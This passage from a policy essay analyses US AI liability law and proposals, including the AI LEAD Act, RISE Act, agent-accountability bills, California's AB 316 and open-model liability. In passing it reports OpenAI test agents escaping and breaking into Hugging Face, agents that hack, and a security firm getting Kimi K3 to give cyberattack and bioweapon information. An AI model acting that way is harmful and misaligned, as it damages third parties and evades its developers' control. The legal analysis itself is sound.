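The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Trump has also said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not specify the penalty.

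A good argument for this approach is that legislators have to guess which harms a technology will cause, while a judge sees a particular injury and the evidence about it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He named state injury law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices as possible grounds for civil cases. But he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, so his testimony supports existing law only as a starting point.

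The main objection is that existing law rarely specifies which company must pay. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents define who is responsible for damage by rogue agents or how careful a developer has to be. Both the developer and the user shape what a model does. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

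Uncertainty about liability can discourage precautions. In the earlier example, A's precaution was worth taking only if A expected to bear at least about 30% of the loss. Suppose A sees a 40% chance that a court would accept the patient's claim, and a court that accepted it would put half the loss on A. A then expects to bear 20% of the loss and does not take the precaution. Uncertainty can also lead a company that fears an enormous award to withdraw a useful product.

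Criminal law has a more specific gap because the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, thinks nobody might be liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Weil has proposed three changes to the law, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026).

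Judges could close some gaps without Congress. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that negligence law borrow the "malfunction doctrine" from product liability, which lets a claimant infer a defect from the way a product failed, without identifying the exact fault. This would help a patient who cannot tell A's contribution from B's. But judges can act only when a suitable case reaches them, and settlements like Garcia's end cases before they set a precedent. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* also doubts that courts and states have the resources, knowledge and uniformity to set clear standards while safety practices are still changing.

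### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed proposal for dividing liability along the chain is the *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley. It treats AI systems as products. According to *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, an analysis by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, this includes AI components inside larger systems. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect, even if it had taken every possible care.

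Deployers would usually face less risk of liability. A clinic would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it and thereby caused the harm. Otherwise the court would have to dismiss the clinic from the case on request, if the developer was also being sued, was within the court's jurisdiction and could pay. Many states already have similar rules for shops that sell a manufacturer's defective product.

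If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the clinic could be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. The clinic could then try to recover the money from the developer, but that right is worth little against a bankrupt company and may be expensive to enforce against a foreign one. Clinics therefore have a reason to check where a supplier is based and whether it is insured before they buy.

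The bill refers to "the developer" as though each product had only one. The transcription product has two, because A developed the model and B developed the product that contains it. If A were a foreign company that American courts could not reach, the patient might argue that the clinic should be liable in A's place, even though the clinic had never dealt with A and B was solvent and already in court. A court might well reject this argument, but adding a sentence to the bill could rule it out.

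A substantial modification is a deliberate change by a deployer that alters the product's purpose, function or design and that the developer had not authorised or reasonably anticipated. The definition has no computing threshold. If A sells fine-tuning as a service, it has authorised B's fine-tuning, so B's change would probably not count, though B would still be a developer of its own product. If a clinic made a similar change through B's approved settings, whether it was liable at all could depend on this definition, so it would need to keep a record of what B had permitted.

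Under another clause, which is hard to interpret, a developer and a deployer who both contributed to the harm may each be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Suppose a developer caused 60% of a $900,000 loss, a clinic that misused the product caused 40%, and the clinic is bankrupt. Under ordinary joint and several liability, the patient could collect all $900,000 from the developer, but the word "portion" suggests only $540,000.

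The bill restricts contracts more than the European directive does. A developer could not make a deployer waive its rights, and a clause that unreasonably limited the developer's liability for harm under the Act would be unenforceable. This should protect B, which would probably count as a deployer of A's model because it operates the model for others to use. It is less clear whether the ban covers an indemnity, because B's promise to repay A's losses shifts A's liability without limiting what A owes the patient.

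The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before offering an AI system there. The attorney general would publish a register of these agents, according to Durbin and Hawley's summary of the bill. This would help someone who already knew that a foreign company had made the model, but it would not show which American products contained that model. A customer of a product like Composer 2 therefore could not use the register to discover the link to Moonshot AI.

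The U.S. Senate bill, S. 2937, had not become law by December 2026. All unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would then have to reintroduce this one.

### Immunity in return for disclosure

The RISE Act, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025), takes the opposite approach for AI that professionals use. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced it in June 2025. The bill would make a developer immune from claims over its product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, used the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before release, and tell professionals about the product's known limitations, failure modes and suitable uses. Immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

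The bill would sensibly let a developer remove trade secrets from the specification only if they had nothing to do with safety, and would require a written justification for each removal. The model card would cover training data sources, test methods, intended uses and limitations. The bill's list does not include the name of the base model, so a developer might gain immunity without publishing the most useful fact for a supply chain map.

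The argument for immunity is that a doctor can judge whether a note makes sense, has a professional duty to the patient and usually has insurance. But a developer could then protect itself by describing a flaw instead of fixing it. In the earlier example, A could prevent most errors far more cheaply than the clinic, but if disclosure made A immune, preventing them would save it nothing in damages. Buyers could still refuse a model with a published flaw, but that works only if they read the documentation and have a better model to choose.

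The developer would also have 30 days to update its documents after discovering a new and material failure mode. If A discovered the confusion of numbers on 1 March and updated its documents on 31 March, it would keep its immunity for wrong doses in between. That is a long time for a clinic to keep using medical software without a warning. The bill would be easier to defend if developers kept immunity for known dangerous errors only when they told customers immediately.

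A lawsuit under this bill would require an unusually exact record of which version the doctor used and what its developer had disclosed by then. The bill had not become law by its original start date, 1 December 2025, and it faces the same January deadline as the AI LEAD Act.

### Bills written for agents

The AI LEAD Act would be a poor fit for the Hugging Face break-in. Under the bill, whether a design is defective depends on the product "at the time of sale or distribution", but OpenAI was still testing the agents. The section on who may sue lists attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, but not companies, even though the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". Several proposals from autumn 2026 deal with agents more directly.

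Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make developers responsible for harm by their agents even if the developers had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. Hugging Face is such a third party because it never agreed to deal with the agents that attacked it.

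Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported that day that they had introduced it. The bill would amend the federal hacking statute to make both operators and developers liable in civil and criminal law. A Taiwanese report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives the conditions. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place.

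This would fill much of the gap over intent, because prosecutors could focus on what people knew about the agent instead of looking for intent in the software. It would also divide responsibility sensibly between a developer that can test for hacking skills and an operator that decides what the agent may do. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not help the patient given the wrong dose.

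The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's December article on the new AI bills. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators might notice dangerous behaviour before it hurts anyone, and their records could later help a court establish what a company knew.

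Strict liability for developers makes good sense when an agent escapes from a test, because the developer chose the model, the test and the safeguards. It is harder to justify when company B builds an agent on company A's model, gives it a customer's passwords and tells it to work unsupervised. A might be able to prevent some of the damage, but B could prevent much of it by limiting the agent's access. The Trump America AI Act, another discussion draft, would put a duty of care on both developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

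Someone harmed by an agent also has to find out whose agent it was. An attack may leave only the network address of a rented server. The cloud company knows who rented the server, that customer knows which model the agent used, and the model's developer may have logs of the agent's requests. OpenAI announced its incident, which spared Hugging Face much of this search, but a smaller operator might say nothing. A duty to report incidents and keep logs would make all three agent proposals more useful.

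Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that their conduct did not cause it or that someone else was partly at fault. AB 316 applies along the whole supply chain and can be used without knowledge of that chain, but only because other law determines how the loss is divided, so A and B could still blame each other.

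| Law or proposal | Who pays | What somebody must know | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers; deployers that substantially modify or misuse a product, or stand in for a developer | What changes the developer authorised, where it is and whether it can pay | Introduced in 2025; not law |
| RISE Act | Often the professional, if the developer made the required disclosures | The version used and what its developer had disclosed by then | Introduced in 2025; not law |
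| CLAIM Act | The agent's developer, even if careful | Whose agent caused the harm | Discussion draft |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of agents that hack | Who ran the agent, and what operator and developer knew about it | Announced in October 2026; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | The developer, for unintended actions against third parties | Whose model caused the harm | Discussion draft |
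| AB 316 | Whoever is liable under other law | Nothing extra | In force since January 2026 |

### Developers who give their models away

Liability could be hardest on developers who publish models for anyone to download. They don't know who uses their models, cannot withdraw downloaded copies and may earn nothing from them. Suppose 10,000 people use a model, and one of them causes a $900,000 loss for which its developer is liable. A company that sells the model could cover the cost by charging each customer $90 more, but a volunteer who gives it away has no paying customers and would probably stop publishing. Researchers and small firms would then depend more on a few large sellers.

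The AI LEAD Act makes this problem worse, perhaps by accident. It has no exemption for free or open-source software, and a developer avoids strict liability for a modification only if it neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated the change. Common open-source licences authorise almost any change, and developers can anticipate that somebody will fine-tune an open model to remove its safeguards, because people regularly do. On a literal reading, a volunteer developer could remain strictly liable for a stranger's dangerous version, while the stranger would not count as having substantially modified the model. The stranger might still be liable for misusing the model, or as the developer of a new product, but the bill should make that clear.

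Supporters of liability can reply that some of the most capable open models come from large companies rather than amateurs. These companies publish them to attract customers or weaken competitors. 葉 reports that Mindgard, a British security firm, got Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. People can also trick models that companies sell online, but the developer of an open model cannot correct copies already downloaded, which is a reason to expect more testing before release.

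More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open models, arguing that they strengthen defences and make AI more transparent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks open models are more likely to have the opposite effect. The letter is about bans and doesn't cover who should pay for an injury. A country could allow open models and still hold a developer liable for releasing one carelessly.

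The component-parts doctrine already offers a reasonable compromise. The Restatement's version applies to those in the business of selling or distributing components, which would exclude most hobbyists. A company that publishes a sound general-purpose model and plays no part in building B's product would not be liable for B's bad design. It could be liable if the model itself was defective, or if its engineers helped B adapt the model for medical notes. B would still be responsible for its own product, and could test it, buy insurance and include the cost in its price much more easily than a volunteer could.

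Congress could write this division into any of the bills by exempting people who publish models outside a business, as the European directive does. It could make companies liable only for dangers that reasonable testing would have found before release and for later changes they helped to make. Some victims would then receive nothing, because the person who removed a model's safeguards may be anonymous or have no money. A compensation fund paid for by the largest developers could cover the worst of these cases without making volunteers liable.
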